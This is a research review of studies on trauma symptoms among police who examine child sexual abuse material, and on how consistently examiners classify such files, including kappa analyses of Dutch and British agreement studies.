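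Even the strongest workplace result, for respect and PTSS, is modest, with a β of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation. Participants also reported both their symptoms and how much respect and control they had, and depression can make a person feel powerless and unappreciated. Whether an agency has a wellness programme is a more factual matter, so mood is less likely to explain that result. However, agencies with programmes probably differ from others in funding, size and management, any of which could be what helps.

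Mitchell and colleagues make a slightly better comparison, between people with few symptoms and people with many, all of whom had similarly high exposure. Of those with few symptoms, 68% said their agency offered ample time off, compared with 36% of those with many. The group with few symptoms was also more likely to have daily opportunities to debrief (32% against 12%) and regular updates about successful cases (29% against 12%). Mitchell and colleagues call this group "resilient" and report that its members had a stronger sense of purpose in life. A strong sense of purpose might protect people, but depression also commonly causes people to lose it.

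### What people do while viewing

The researchers asked the 500 about each of 20 things they might do to make viewing easier. About half often took breaks, and these people had slightly less PTSS (β = −0.09). Those who talked to other officers on the case had fewer symptoms on both scales. Turning the sound down or off, which 53% often did, was unrelated to symptoms but was associated with somewhat greater satisfaction with life. Drinking alcohol after work was associated with more PTSS (β = 0.15), as was eating sugary snacks while viewing (β = 0.19).

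Making the image smaller was also associated with more PTSS (β = 0.12). A smaller picture is unlikely to be more traumatic, so the more likely explanation is that distress leads people to shrink images. Suppose that, without shrinking images, some examiners would score 12 on the PTSS scale and the rest would score 6. If the high scorers start shrinking images and their scores fall to 10, the technique has helped everyone who used it, but a survey would find an average of 10 among people who shrink images and 6 among people who do not. An agency that discouraged shrinking because of that survey would make its staff's symptoms worse.

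Because the survey was cross-sectional, it cannot show whether distress came before or after the factors linked to it. This limit also applies to the encouraging results. Breaks may help, or people may take more of them in agencies that are pleasant to work for anyway. One of the four PTSS questions asks about feeling distant or cut off from other people. An examiner who feels that way will probably talk less to colleagues, so talking less may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause.

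Statistical adjustment can account only for factors the researchers measured. Most of the relationship between image size and PTSS remained (β = 0.10) after they adjusted for violent content, so a more violent caseload is unlikely to fully explain why some people both shrink images and have symptoms. But they did not ask about earlier trauma or previous mental illness, and adjustment cannot show whether the shrinking or the symptoms started first.

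### Which material is hardest

In interviews, investigators often name sound, very young victims and violence as the hardest things to deal with. In the survey of 500, violence was weakly related to PTSS, but sound (β = 0.05) and children aged five or under (β = 0.003) had no significant relationship with it. The interviews and the survey need not conflict, because something can be very hard to see or hear without leaving symptoms a month later. Many people who find sound unbearable can also switch it off, and do so.

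Content appears to matter more when the questions are specifically about CSAM. In *Sexual posttraumatic stress among investigators of child sexual abuse material*, Gewirtz-Meydan, Mitchell and O'Brien used four other questions from the same survey, about trauma symptoms that arise during sex. Three mentioned CSAM directly, for example by asking how often images from work came to mind. People who saw the listed types of content more often scored higher on these symptoms (β = 0.19 before adjustment, 0.17 after). The same measure of content was not significantly related to general PTSS. Years in the work, days of viewing and numbers of images again made no difference.

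The fourth question was about feeling distant from a partner and didn't mention CSAM. Answers to it had no significant relationship with the overall content score. The difference between this result and the others is small enough to be due to chance, but it fits the idea that general questionnaires miss some of the material's effect. The sexual nature of CSAM could also explain why it affects this part of life in particular.

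This evidence is very incomplete, because only 185 of the 500 people answered all four questions. People with more depression, anxiety and PTSS were more likely to answer at least one, so the replies probably overstate how common these symptoms are. They may also distort the relationship between symptoms and content.

Some studies find that the amount of exposure matters. In the survey of 28 federal investigators by Perez and colleagues, those with greater exposure had more STS, and Hurrell and colleagues found more STS among detectives who had interviewed more children. In a later master's thesis that Perez supervised, *The Dirty Work Of Law Enforcement*, Harms (2011) studied federal officers who worked with child pornography and other sexual violence. Harms found that neither the number of cases nor the length of time in the work predicted STS or burnout, but officers' emotional reactions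 to the work did.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With 28 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study that small would detect it only if chance inflated it several times over. The survey of 500 can detect much weaker relationships, so the lack of one with the amount of viewing is stronger evidence there.

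### Investigators and forensic examiners

Forensic examiners usually see more CSAM than investigators do, so comparing the two groups is another way to test whether quantity matters. *Trauma behind the keyboard* (Gewirtz-Meydan, Mitchell and O'Brien, 2024) compared 248 respondents who were only investigators with 222 who did forensic examination, more than half of whom also investigated. The forensic examiners viewed more images and videos, on more days a month, and had been doing so for longer. They were also less likely to learn how a case ended.

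Despite this, the two groups had similar levels of intrusion, arousal, anxiety, depression and burnout. The only difference was that the forensic examiners had slightly more avoidance. A randomly chosen forensic examiner would have a higher avoidance score than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers suggest that forensic examiners keep an emotional distance from the images in order to do technical work on them. If so, some of the avoidance scored as a symptom on the questionnaire may be a way of working, although the researchers also note that avoidance can prolong distress.

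Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues then carried out a network analysis, in which each measure is a point and the line between two points shows how closely they are related after allowing for all the others. They concluded that avoidance has more to do with workload and control among investigators, and with particular kinds of content among forensic examiners. With 29 measures there are 406 possible lines, and testing each one for a difference between the groups at the 5% level could produce up to about 20 differences by chance. The researchers found 16, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Another study should test the contrast before agencies design separate support for the two jobs around it.

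Other comparisons disagree on whether investigators or forensic examiners are worse off. Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Seigfried-Spellar, in which investigators were more distressed than forensic examiners but also more satisfied with their jobs, and one by Strickland and colleagues (2023), which found more anxiety and burnout among forensic examiners. This disagreement makes it doubtful that forensic work in itself explains the high rate of secondary traumatic stress that Gullon-Scott and Johnson found among British digital forensic investigators.

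### Personality, sex and parenthood

*Extraversion, neuroticism and secondary trauma in Internet child abuse investigators* (Tehrani, 2016) reports a survey of 126 British investigators who completed a personality test and symptom questionnaires. STS was more common among investigators who were introverted, female, or high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and to feel negative emotions strongly. Tehrani suggested using psychological screening to identify people who may need more support.

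The finding on neuroticism is plausible, but it partly reflects overlap between the questionnaires. Tests of neuroticism typically include questions about often being tense, moody or easily upset, and STS questionnaires cover irritability, poor sleep and feeling jumpy. Someone whose job has made them anxious could therefore score high on both. To show that personality precedes distress, an employer would have to test recruits before they saw any material and follow them afterwards. Introversion raises a similar problem, since people with STS often withdraw from others.

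The evidence on sex differences is inconsistent. In the American survey, women had more sexual trauma symptoms than men (β = 0.24 after adjustment) and more anxiety, but no more depression, general PTSS or burnout. Redmond and colleagues found no such differences in their British survey. As possible explanations for the American result, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues point out that women are more likely to have experienced sexual abuse themselves and that more of the children in CSAM are girls. Their survey did not cover respondents' own histories of abuse or how far they identified with victims, so it cannot test either explanation.

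In the survey of 500, having children or grandchildren made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or PTSS, although many examiners with children say that the work makes them more protective. Gewirtz-Meydan, O'Brien and Mitchell, in *Correlates of intimate relationship satisfaction among investigators of child sexual abuse material*, found that fathers were less satisfied with their relationships than other men (β = −0.21), with no such gap among women. But bringing up children strains many couples, and without a comparison group of fathers in other jobs there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from CSAM.

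This paper and most of the other American ones use data from the same survey, so their results do not independently confirm one another. For example, the paper on relationships reports correlations of 0.03 between CSAM content and PTSD symptoms and 0.07 between content and burnout, as expected from the main results.

### Whether distress grows or fades

Some examiners say they get used to the material. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that a reaction weakens as its trigger becomes familiar. If it happens, symptoms might be worst in the first months and then decline. Others worry that the harm builds up over a career. In the survey of 500, people who had worked on CSAM for many years had about the same symptoms as newcomers, which at first sight supports neither view.

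A flat result like this could occur because habituation and accumulated harm cancel each other out, or because survivorship bias hides the harm. Emotional numbness is a symptom of STS, so an examiner who no longer feels anything when viewing abuse may have adapted or may be unwell.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that among content moderators, who review material for online platforms, STS was lower the longer they had been with the company. This is consistent with habituation, but moderators see many kinds of material, and those who coped badly may have left before the later questionnaires.

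*Longitudinal Examination of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Law Enforcement* (Craun, Bourke and colleagues, 2014) is the study that applies most closely to examiners. It surveyed US marshals' staff over three years. STS scores stayed fairly stable from year to year, without the steady rise expected if harm accumulated. Age, sex and other personal characteristics were not related to STS. Staff who reported more support from their supervisors had lower STS a year later, and those who more often coped through denial had higher STS.

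Dropout among the most troubled people does not seem to explain the stable scores. Craun and colleagues report that those who left the study after the second year had found disturbing media less difficult to deal with than those who stayed. But people who left the study did not necessarily leave their jobs, and three years of stable scores among experienced staff cannot show what happened when they first saw the material.

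The result for denial fits Anke Ehlers and David Clark's influential theory of PTSD, in which symptoms persist partly because people avoid thinking the trauma through. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) extends that theory to analysts who encounter trauma through their work. On this account, two analysts could view the same files and fare very differently depending on how they interpreted and dealt with them, which would help explain why the number of images viewed predicts so little of the distress.

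Craun and colleagues measured denial and support a year before the later symptoms, so those symptoms cannot have caused either. This makes their study stronger evidence than a single survey, but earlier symptoms could still have caused both. STS was stable, so a deputy who was already distressed in the first year might have coped through denial, felt let down by a supervisor, and still been distressed a year later for some other reason. A better test would compare deputies who began with the same level of STS but had different supervisors, or follow individual examiners through months of heavy and light viewing.

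## What do investigators' own reports say about the effect on their work?

Researchers have asked examiners to rate their own capacity to do the job, or interviewed them about how they cope with it. These accounts suggest that distressed examiners feel less able to work and that many examiners limit how long or how closely they look at the material. They do not show whether examiners make more mistakes as a result, and no published study appears to have measured whether those with more symptoms do worse work.

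The survey outcomes listed in the review by Lundmark and colleagues do not include error rates, missed evidence or decision time. Fifteen papers measured trauma symptoms. Burnout, anxiety, depression and general wellbeing each appeared in five papers, and parenting, intention to leave, and satisfaction with work or life each appeared in one or two. The review looked only for studies of wellbeing, but any study linking symptoms to performance would have had to measure wellbeing too, so the search should have found a peer-reviewed one on police. The more recent review by Cullen and Duran also reports on distress, its risk factors and coping. An agency could have privately compared symptoms with performance using its own quality checks, but none seems to have published the results.

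Some papers say that distress harms investigators' work. *Protecting the protectors*, for example, states that mental health problems can interfere with investigators' duties, but the claim comes from an earlier paper.

The most direct figure comes from a survey described in an article by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Of those surveyed, 24% agreed that the stress of viewing the material reduced their productivity, and 18% wanted to change role. To agree with the statement about productivity, respondents had to judge both that their output had fallen and that viewing was the reason. The 24% could therefore include investigators who were actually worn down by their backlog, and leave out those who had started to miss things without slowing down.

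### Work ability in seven police forces

Noreen Tehrani, who carried out the 2016 survey on personality, published a much larger one in 2018. She sent screening questionnaires to 2,798 child protection officers and staff in seven British police forces. About 2,300 (82%) replied, which leaves much less room for volunteer bias than in most surveys of examiners. But many people in child protection mainly interview children and suspects, so her results are only partly about CSAM.

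The questionnaires measured anxiety, depression, secondary trauma, primary trauma (symptoms from events the person experienced first-hand) and work ability, which is a worker's own rating of their capacity to do the job. People commonly score their current work ability from 0 to 10 against the best it has ever been.

Work ability was related to all four kinds of symptom (p < 0.001), which probably means that people with more symptoms felt less able to work. With 2,300 respondents, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant at that level, so the p-value gives little indication of how strong the relationship was. Work ability, time in the job and adverse childhood experiences together explained between 12% and 23% of the variation in symptoms. Work ability alone cannot have explained more than that, so its correlation with any of the four kinds of symptom was at most about 0.48 (the square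 root of 0.23).

Even a correlation of that size would reveal very little about accuracy. If symptoms and work ability correlate at −0.48, and work ability and accurate grading correlate at 0.3 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the correlation between symptoms and accuracy could be anything from −0.98 to 0.69. Work ability covers much more than judgement, so the people who feel least able to work may not be the ones who make the mistakes. An analyst with a bad back might give herself a low score and still grade every file correctly, while a colleague who has stopped caring might make mistakes despite feeling perfectly fit.

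Poor sleep and intrusive images could reduce a person's capacity to work, but falling behind at work can also make people anxious or depressed. Tehrani used work ability to explain symptoms, rather than the reverse. Childhood adversity could contribute to both, since it was related to work ability, anxiety, depression and primary trauma.

A person can lose confidence in their ability for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues, 2020), a later British study, includes an interview with a digital forensics technician who had told managers about struggling with the images. The managers asked for proof and then tried to keep the technician off such cases. The technician concluded, "Now I am not good at my job", became anxious and depressed, and needed medication.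 The account mentions no fault in the technician's work.

Repeated surveys could help establish whether STS or reduced work ability comes first. Craun and colleagues followed STS in police staff for three years, and a similar study could also ask about work ability each year. It would still need a separate measure of accuracy.

### What interviewees report and what they cannot know

The most reassuring findings come from telephone interviews with 32 Australian investigators from nine jurisdictions, reported in *Police officers' perceptions of the challenges involved in Internet Child Exploitation investigation* (Powell, Cassematis and colleagues, 2014). According to Lundmark and colleagues, 30 of the 32 said that the work had no substantial negative impact on their wellbeing and that they would recommend it to others. The investigators did not regard viewing the material as a major source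 of stress. They complained about working relationships, workload and resources, and their physical surroundings, and Powell and colleagues concluded that these problems restricted "investigative capacity". The study gives little reason to think that viewing the material also hinders investigations.

Thirty-two people are too few to rule out a sizeable problem. If they were a random sample, two people reporting harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. People who deny substantial harm can also have symptoms that might affect their work. Powell, Cassematis and colleagues (2015) described investigators' reactions in a separate paper, *Police officers' perceptions of their reactions to viewing internet child exploitation material*. Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023) cite it and an earlier Canadian study for reports of headaches, mood swings, exhaustion, lost sleep and numbness.

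Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed 22 people in one English police force, most of them digital forensics technicians. Seven described flashbacks, and seven said they thought about the material outside work, some of them in nightmares. These episodes were generally brief and occasional, and seemed to have little effect on people's ability to do the job. One detective reasoned that anyone who often had nightmares would be unable to continue. If that is right, interviews with serving staff will miss the people whose work suffered most.

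Two other British interview studies are less reassuring. For *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023) interviewed seven analysts from one specialist unit, who had done the job for three to 15 years. All seven said it harmed their mental health. The 40 analysts and other back-office staff whom Duran and Woodhams interviewed also described many symptoms, though these staff worked on all kinds of violent crime.

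None of the interviewees quoted in these three studies describes putting a file in the wrong category or missing a clue. This is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because the researchers asked mainly about feelings and coping. Examiners may also be reluctant to admit errors that a defence lawyer could use, and they cannot report errors they do not know about. An examiner who overlooks a detail in the background of a picture usually gets no sign that it was there, and the analysts in Strickland and colleagues' study complained that they seldom heard what happened to their cases.

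One technician in Denk-Florea and colleagues' study commented on accuracy while praising an AI tool that had put 92% of files in the right category: "It is better than what we do haha." This was a joke rather than an estimate, but it suggests that at least one person in the job did not assume that people sort files accurately.

### Avoiding and rushing the material

Symptoms could still worsen examiners' work in at least four ways. Examiners might avoid or rush the material, lose concentration, become too suspicious or cynical to judge ambiguous cases fairly, or leave and take their experience with them. For each, research would have to show both that symptoms change what examiners do and that the change makes the work worse.

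There is good evidence that examiners limit their viewing. University of New Hampshire's *Strategies Police Use to Promote Wellbeing When Reviewing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) reports that, in the survey of 500 American investigators and forensic examiners, 59% often tried not to focus on any image or video for too long, and 49% often concentrated on particular factors rather than on the activity shown. The British technicians viewed images as thumbnails, turned off the sound and watched only short parts of videos. Of Duran and Woodhams' 40 interviewees, 12 avoided material that resembled their own lives, such as cases involving children after they had become parents, and eight avoided listening to audio.

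Some of this avoidance does very little harm to the investigation. Wößner and Graf (2016), in *Psychological Stress and Coping Strategies among Child Pornography Police Investigators*, interviewed five experienced German investigators, some of whom skimmed material they already knew or looked at pictures in galleries. Skimming is a sensible way to deal with familiar files. Avoidance can also be harmless if somebody else does the work. Denk-Florea and colleagues' interviewees swapped cases with coworkers whose children were the same age as the victims, which may have given those cases to people better able to handle them.

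Turning off the sound is riskier. Two of the German investigators usually watched videos without it. One of them also described how hard it was to hear a local dialect and realise that the victims lived nearby. A dialect can help police find a child, but an investigator who mutes the video will miss it unless somebody listens later. Thumbnails could also hide small visual clues, though the British technicians said they examined evidence in more detail when they had to.

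It is less clear that symptoms cause examiners to look away. Healthy examiners use the same techniques as a precaution, and some agencies encourage this. In the survey of 500, people who shrank images had slightly more PTSS, but those who turned down the sound did not. Wößner and Graf, summarising the Australian interviews, mention refusal to work as one of the poorer ways of coping. Supervisors would notice this most extreme form of avoidance at once, but they might never notice an examiner who looked at each file for two seconds less.

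Examiners who describe being rushed usually blame targets and backlogs. Of Duran and Woodhams' 40 interviewees, 28 found meeting deadlines a strain and felt that managers cared more about the quantity of work than its quality. One of Strickland and colleagues' analysts described a "sausage factory mentality", and another said there was no time to polish a case before moving on to the next. A heavy caseload could both distress examiners and force them to hurry. Symptoms and mistakes would then rise together even if the symptoms did not cause the mistakes, so a study of the two would also need to record workload.

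### Tiredness, concentration and over-involvement

There is less evidence on concentration. Trouble concentrating is a symptom of STS, so an examiner with a high STS score may well have reported it, but general difficulty over the past week does not show that the person loses concentration while grading files. No study appears to have tested examiners' attention and compared the results with their symptoms.

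About half of Duran and Woodhams' interviewees slept badly because of the material. Five who lived alone described isolation and overtime, which Duran and Woodhams link to intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and decreased productivity. In their account, these problems began with monthly targets rather than with the images. Strickland and colleagues' analysts found grading draining, and most had at some point taken a different kind of case, such as fraud, to recover. One said that caring about the work used to be second nature but now took a conscious effort. The analyst was evidently still making that effort, and the interview does not show whether the work had changed.

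Some examiners have the opposite problem and become too involved. One of Duran and Woodhams' interviewees, a parent, doubted they could hold back emotion if anyone spoke to them during a child case. Another described being close to an "emotional meltdown" over a victim's detailed report. Such feelings could easily interrupt careful work, but they can also help people persevere. One of Strickland and colleagues' analysts said that wanting to identify and protect the child helped him focus and look past the images. The same degree of involvement might therefore affect different examiners' work in different ways.

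### Suspicion and cynicism

Interviewees often say the job has made them suspicious, but nearly all their examples come from private life. Duran and Woodhams report that 28 of their 40 interviewees were hypervigilant. One had driven past a man holding a young girl's hand and hoped she was not in danger. Some analysts in Strickland and colleagues' study felt guilty about assuming the worst of people.

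The same suspicion could carry over into grading, but the evidence that it distorts professional judgement is weak. Duran and Woodhams write that greater awareness of crime affected their interviewees' decision-making, but they give no example of a decision at work. Grading a file also differs from judging a stranger, because examiners apply written legal categories and, in some organisations, colleagues check the result.

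It is also unclear which way any bias would run. One analyst saw a toddler falling from a climbing frame and reached out, but then held back for fear of how touching someone else's child would look. The job had made this analyst more alert to danger but less willing to act. Repeated exposure might also make milder material seem less serious than it is. Twelve of Denk-Florea and colleagues' 22 interviewees described becoming desensitised, and two worried about how this was affecting them, including their sense of right and wrong. Any who had begun to grade files more leniently might not have noticed.

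### Losing experienced examiners

The link between symptoms and the wish to leave is the best supported of the four, because the evidence comes from surveys as well as interviews. In two of the surveys that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed, people with more STS were more inclined to quit. Ten of Duran and Woodhams' 40 interviewees intended to leave if they found something better, and one had already changed roles. The longer-serving analysts in Strickland and colleagues' study were looking for ways to leave, and one said the job "definitely has a shelf life".

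Their departure could matter because much of the skill is specialised. Slane, Martin and colleagues studied the expertise of internet child exploitation investigators, alongside the views of child protection and mental health workers. A new recruit can read the legal categories in a day, but presumably takes much longer to learn to recognise a series of images or to know which background details are worth pursuing. If a unit stays the same size and everyone stays for nine years, about one examiner in nine will be in their first year at any time. If everyone stays for only three years, about one in three will be.

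Agencies can lose expertise when staff move to other units, even if no one resigns. Some analysts in Strickland and colleagues' study hid their difficulties because they feared that managers would see them as a liability and redeploy them. The technician who asked for help in Denk-Florea and colleagues' study ended up in another unit. A manager in the same force said that regular rotation made it hard to learn which team members could cope with a sensitive case. A detective there worried about officers who had been drafted into work they never wanted.

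Most of the evidence concerns intentions to leave, and nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of new and experienced examiners after a period of high turnover. Some departures might even improve the work, if the people who leave are exhausted and their replacements are keen. Among the seven analysts Strickland and colleagues studied, those with under five years in the job seemed to enjoy it more, but with so few people, this is weak evidence of who did it better.

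### Why detachment may help

Several behaviours that look like symptoms may be useful at work. Twenty-two of Duran and Woodhams' interviewees said they processed distressing material at a shallow level, meaning that they concentrated on coding it or solving the crime and avoided becoming attached to the victim. Eleven treated the material as a puzzle. One of the German investigators saw the picture "only as a thing", and others thought mainly about whether it showed abuse and how old the child was. Graders have to answer those two questions, so one who thinks about little else may grade more consistently than one who is imagining the child's suffering.

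Investigators who deal with victims in person say something similar. For *Child abuse investigation*, Wright, Powell and Ridge (2006) interviewed 25 Australian police officers. Many said that some desensitisation let them stay empathetic yet detached. One detective found it helpful to concentrate on doing a good investigation and preparing the case for court. However, managers had supplied the names of potential interviewees and may have suggested officers who were coping well. *You Don't See the World Through the Same Eyes*, a study of police staff who work on sexual offences, also treats setting aside personal reactions as part of staying objective.

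How emotional detachment affects examiners' work depends largely on whether they also pay less attention. Someone who feels nothing can still study a picture closely, and distress can make an examiner look away. Most of the interviews do not separate detachment from inattention, and Lundmark and colleagues leave open whether desensitisation protects examiners and makes them more productive or harms them over time. Desensitisation may also suit some tasks better than others, since categorising a file requires attention to a few features, while identifying a victim can depend on a detail that nobody knew to look for.

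Examiners' confidence in their work is also evidence against a general decline, though not strong evidence. The federal investigators surveyed by Perez and colleagues scored high on professional efficacy despite widespread exhaustion, and Strickland and colleagues' analysts still believed they helped put dangerous people in prison. People who think their work matters have a reason to do it carefully, but they can still misjudge a particular file.

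## How consistently do examiners classify the material?

Examiners agree on the label for most files but often disagree about those near the legal threshold. Inter-rater agreement (how often two or more people give a file the same label) is the closest thing to a published measure of the quality of their work. Accuracy is much harder to measure because there is seldom a known correct answer. Police often do not know the identity or age of the child in a picture, and a court ultimately decides whether the picture is indecent.

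Frequent disagreement between examiners means frequent mistakes, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they label a file differently. Frequent agreement does not show that they are accurate, since they can make the same mistake. If everyone in a unit slowly became more lenient, through habit or exhaustion, they would agree as often as before while classifying more illegal files as legal.

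### The Dutch police experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, first interviewed 14 people from seven organisations, including police, hotlines and Interpol, about how they check material before adding it to a hash database. Two of the organisations required triple verification, in which three people must give a file the same label. Another had recently gone from three reviewers to two, and one varied the number with the difficulty of the file. Only some let reviewers see how colleagues had voted.

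The researchers then compared these arrangements in an experiment with the Dutch National Police in May 2025. The police chose 2,031 images and videos that one reviewer had already labelled. Two more reviewers, who classify such files every day, labelled each one as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". They voted on the first 1,000 items without seeing earlier votes, and could see earlier votes on the remaining 1,031.

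*Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), the master's thesis the paper is based on, gives the full counts for the blind phase. The counts total 1,140 because the police software groups near-identical files for a single decision but lists each file separately in the results.

| | Rater B: animal pornography | Rater B: CSAM | Rater B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: animal pornography | 50 | 1 | 1 | 52 |
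| Rater A: CSAM | 2 | 863 | 54 | 919 |
| Rater A: other | 0 | 63 | 106 | 169 |
| Total | 52 | 927 | 161 | 1,140 |

The raters agreed on 1,019 files, or 89.4%. That sounds high, but both of them labelled about 81% of the files as CSAM, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

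Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over all labels. If the raters labelled files at random in these proportions, they would both choose CSAM for 65.6% of files, "other" for 2.1% and animal pornography for 0.2%, a total of 67.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) = 0.670, which means the raters achieved about two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect".

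These figures also give a rough minimum for the error rate. The raters disagreed on 10.6% of the files. If each file has one correct label, at least one rater was wrong on each of those files, so the two raters mislabelled an average of at least 5.3% of the files. The true rate could be much higher, because this minimum leaves out files that both raters mislabelled in the same way.

Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a file was CSAM or "other", meaning outside the two criminal categories. At least one of the two experienced reviewers chose "other" for 224 files, but both chose it for only 106 of these (47%). When one reviewer chose "other", the second disagreed more than a third of the time.

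Raw agreement in the blind phase was almost the same for videos (91.1%) and images (89.0%), but kappa was 0.812 for videos and 0.601 for images. Rottier and colleagues suggest that videos offer clearer cues, but most of the gap in kappa comes from animal pornography, which made up nearly a quarter of the videos and under 1% of the images. The raters rarely disagreed about it, and having another common category lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. Without the files that either rater put in that category, raw agreement is 89% for both formats, and kappa is 0.46 for videos and 0.60 for images. The kappa for videos is imprecise because only 155 remain, but there is no reason here to think that examiners judge videos more consistently.

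### Whether seeing earlier votes helps

When the raters could see earlier votes, raw agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.893. Disagreements fell from 121 to 40, even though there were more files. Seeing an earlier vote may have prompted raters to look again at something they had missed. It may also have led them to go along with a colleague, which would raise agreement without improving their judgments.

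Part of the increase in agreement may be unrelated to the votes, because the raters labelled different files in the two phases. Rater A chose "other" for 15% of the files in the blind phase and only 7% in the second. If the second batch contained half as many borderline files, disagreement might have fallen from 10.6% to about 5%. It fell to 2.9%, so the visible votes probably had some effect. But the votes may also have reduced the share of "other" labels, if seeing a colleague's vote for CSAM persuaded a hesitant rater to choose it too.

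The raters did not always follow the first reviewer's vote, which they could see. In 76 cases they agreed with each other but not with the first reviewer, though the last person to vote could have been following the second. In a focus group afterwards, one rater said, "In some doubt cases, I looked at what the others answered." The raters also said they were more likely to follow a colleague they knew and trusted than a new one, and that they would not follow a vote they could not defend in court.

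Rottier and colleagues also found that the two raters agreed slightly more often when rater A voted last (98.0%) than when rater B did (96.2%). They suggest that rater A was more easily influenced. However, the difference is only just significant (p = 0.042), and the test treats near-identical files as separate decisions. The raters also voted last on different sets of files, so one set may have been easier.

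Conformity would defeat the purpose of having several reviewers, because if the first makes a mistake and the next two defer to it, only one person has really judged the file. Rottier and colleagues therefore recommend blind review by three people for criminal evidence, and would mostly limit visible votes in police work to training and later discussion of difficult cases. This is sensible even though their experiment could not show which condition produced more correct labels.

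### Two British studies

Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, had five people independently judge whether images from one convicted offender's case were indecent images of children. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national police unit on child sexual abuse. The others were two detectives and two civilian police employees whose current jobs did not involve classifying such images, though one had done so in the past. For each pair of these five people, between 1,212 and 2,233 images were judged by both.

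Raw agreement between pairs ranged from 87% to 95%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Only four of the ten pairs reached the 0.61 that the researchers considered acceptable. Kappa was much lower than raw agreement because most of the images were lawful, so two people could agree on about 90% of them mainly by marking the same images as lawful. Of the images that at least one member of a pair marked as illegal, both marked only 30% to 60%. If an investigation had relied on one of these coders, the number of images counted as illegal would have depended heavily on which coder it used.

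In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) repeated the exercise with five digital forensic analysts from a British police force, who had classified this material daily for between three and a half and 12 years. Rottier and colleagues describe the raters in the earlier British research as not doing this work routinely, which is true of the first study but not of this one.

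The analysts coded 100 files, 99 of which went into the analysis. Agreement on the legal categories A, B and C was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.91. This does not establish that specialists are much more consistent than other police staff, because the two groups did different tasks. Every analyst placed all 99 files in one of the three illegal categories, so the kappa measures agreement on how serious an illegal image was. It provides almost no evidence about whether the analysts would agree on which images were illegal. The Dutch raters, who were also specialists, disagreed most on that question.

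The analysts agreed less about age. Their average estimates for the same children ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 years, and the highest and lowest estimates for a single image were typically four to five years apart. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on numerical ratings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.63 for exact ages and 0.73 when the researchers ignored some analysts' tendency to guess older than others. The analysts normally decide only whether a person is under 18, so a gap of four years makes no legal difference if the child is plainly very young.

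### An audit with almost no disagreement

In a much larger audit in the United States, Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates online content, reviewed 538,922 images and videos on the hash list that NCMEC shares with technology companies. Its moderators checked each file twice and, in sharp contrast to the result above, upheld 99.99% of them. Of the 59 exceptions, 50 did not meet the federal definition of child pornography. Only two were exceptions because the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 from the list.

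The audit is good evidence that NCMEC's list contains few lawful images, but it does not show that examiners rarely disagree. NCMEC adds a file only after several reviews, which should keep out most of the borderline cases that the Dutch raters disagreed about. The moderators also knew that every file was already on the list, and their task was to agree or disagree with NCMEC's decision. According to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, the moderators used NCMEC's review system and protocols, although NCMEC did not direct their decisions. They did not look at files that NCMEC had left off the list, so the audit could not detect illegal material that NCMEC had missed.

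The nine moderators also worked fast, completing almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, or about 3,000 each per working day. They spent 40% to 65% of their time reviewing, which in an eight-hour day allows roughly four to six seconds per file, and 60% of the files were videos. That leaves little time to question a doubtful case, though it may be enough to confirm an obvious one.

According to IWF's *Audits and inspections*, outside inspectors examine the hotline every two years, in addition to the daily checks by IWF's own quality assurance team. In 2022 IWF asked four inspectors, led by a retired High Court judge, to check whether staff made consistent decisions. The inspectors published a report but shared their specialists' detailed conclusions only within IWF.

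### Why examiners disagree

Raters had trouble judging age in all three studies of agreement. They found young children easy to recognise and teenagers hard, since puberty begins at different ages and some 15-year-olds look older than some adults. Poor image quality and unfamiliarity made the task harder. The British analysts were less confident about boys and about children who were not white, and one suggested that this was because most of the victims they saw were white girls.

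Training may not solve the problem. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cattaneo and colleagues, who asked doctors and lay people to judge whether women in legal pornography were under 18. Both groups did poorly, and the doctors, who included paediatricians and forensic pathologists, did no better than the lay people. Unlike the studies of agreement, this one could measure accuracy because the women's ages were known. But all of them were adults, so the study shows only how often people mistake adults for children, not how often they mistake children for adults.

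A picture's context can also be ambiguous. A photograph of an undressed child may come from a family holiday or from an abuser, and the raters had to infer which from the pose, framing and setting. The Dutch focus group reviewed 49 disputed files, and its raters mentioned pose, framing or intent 17 times and age 20 times.

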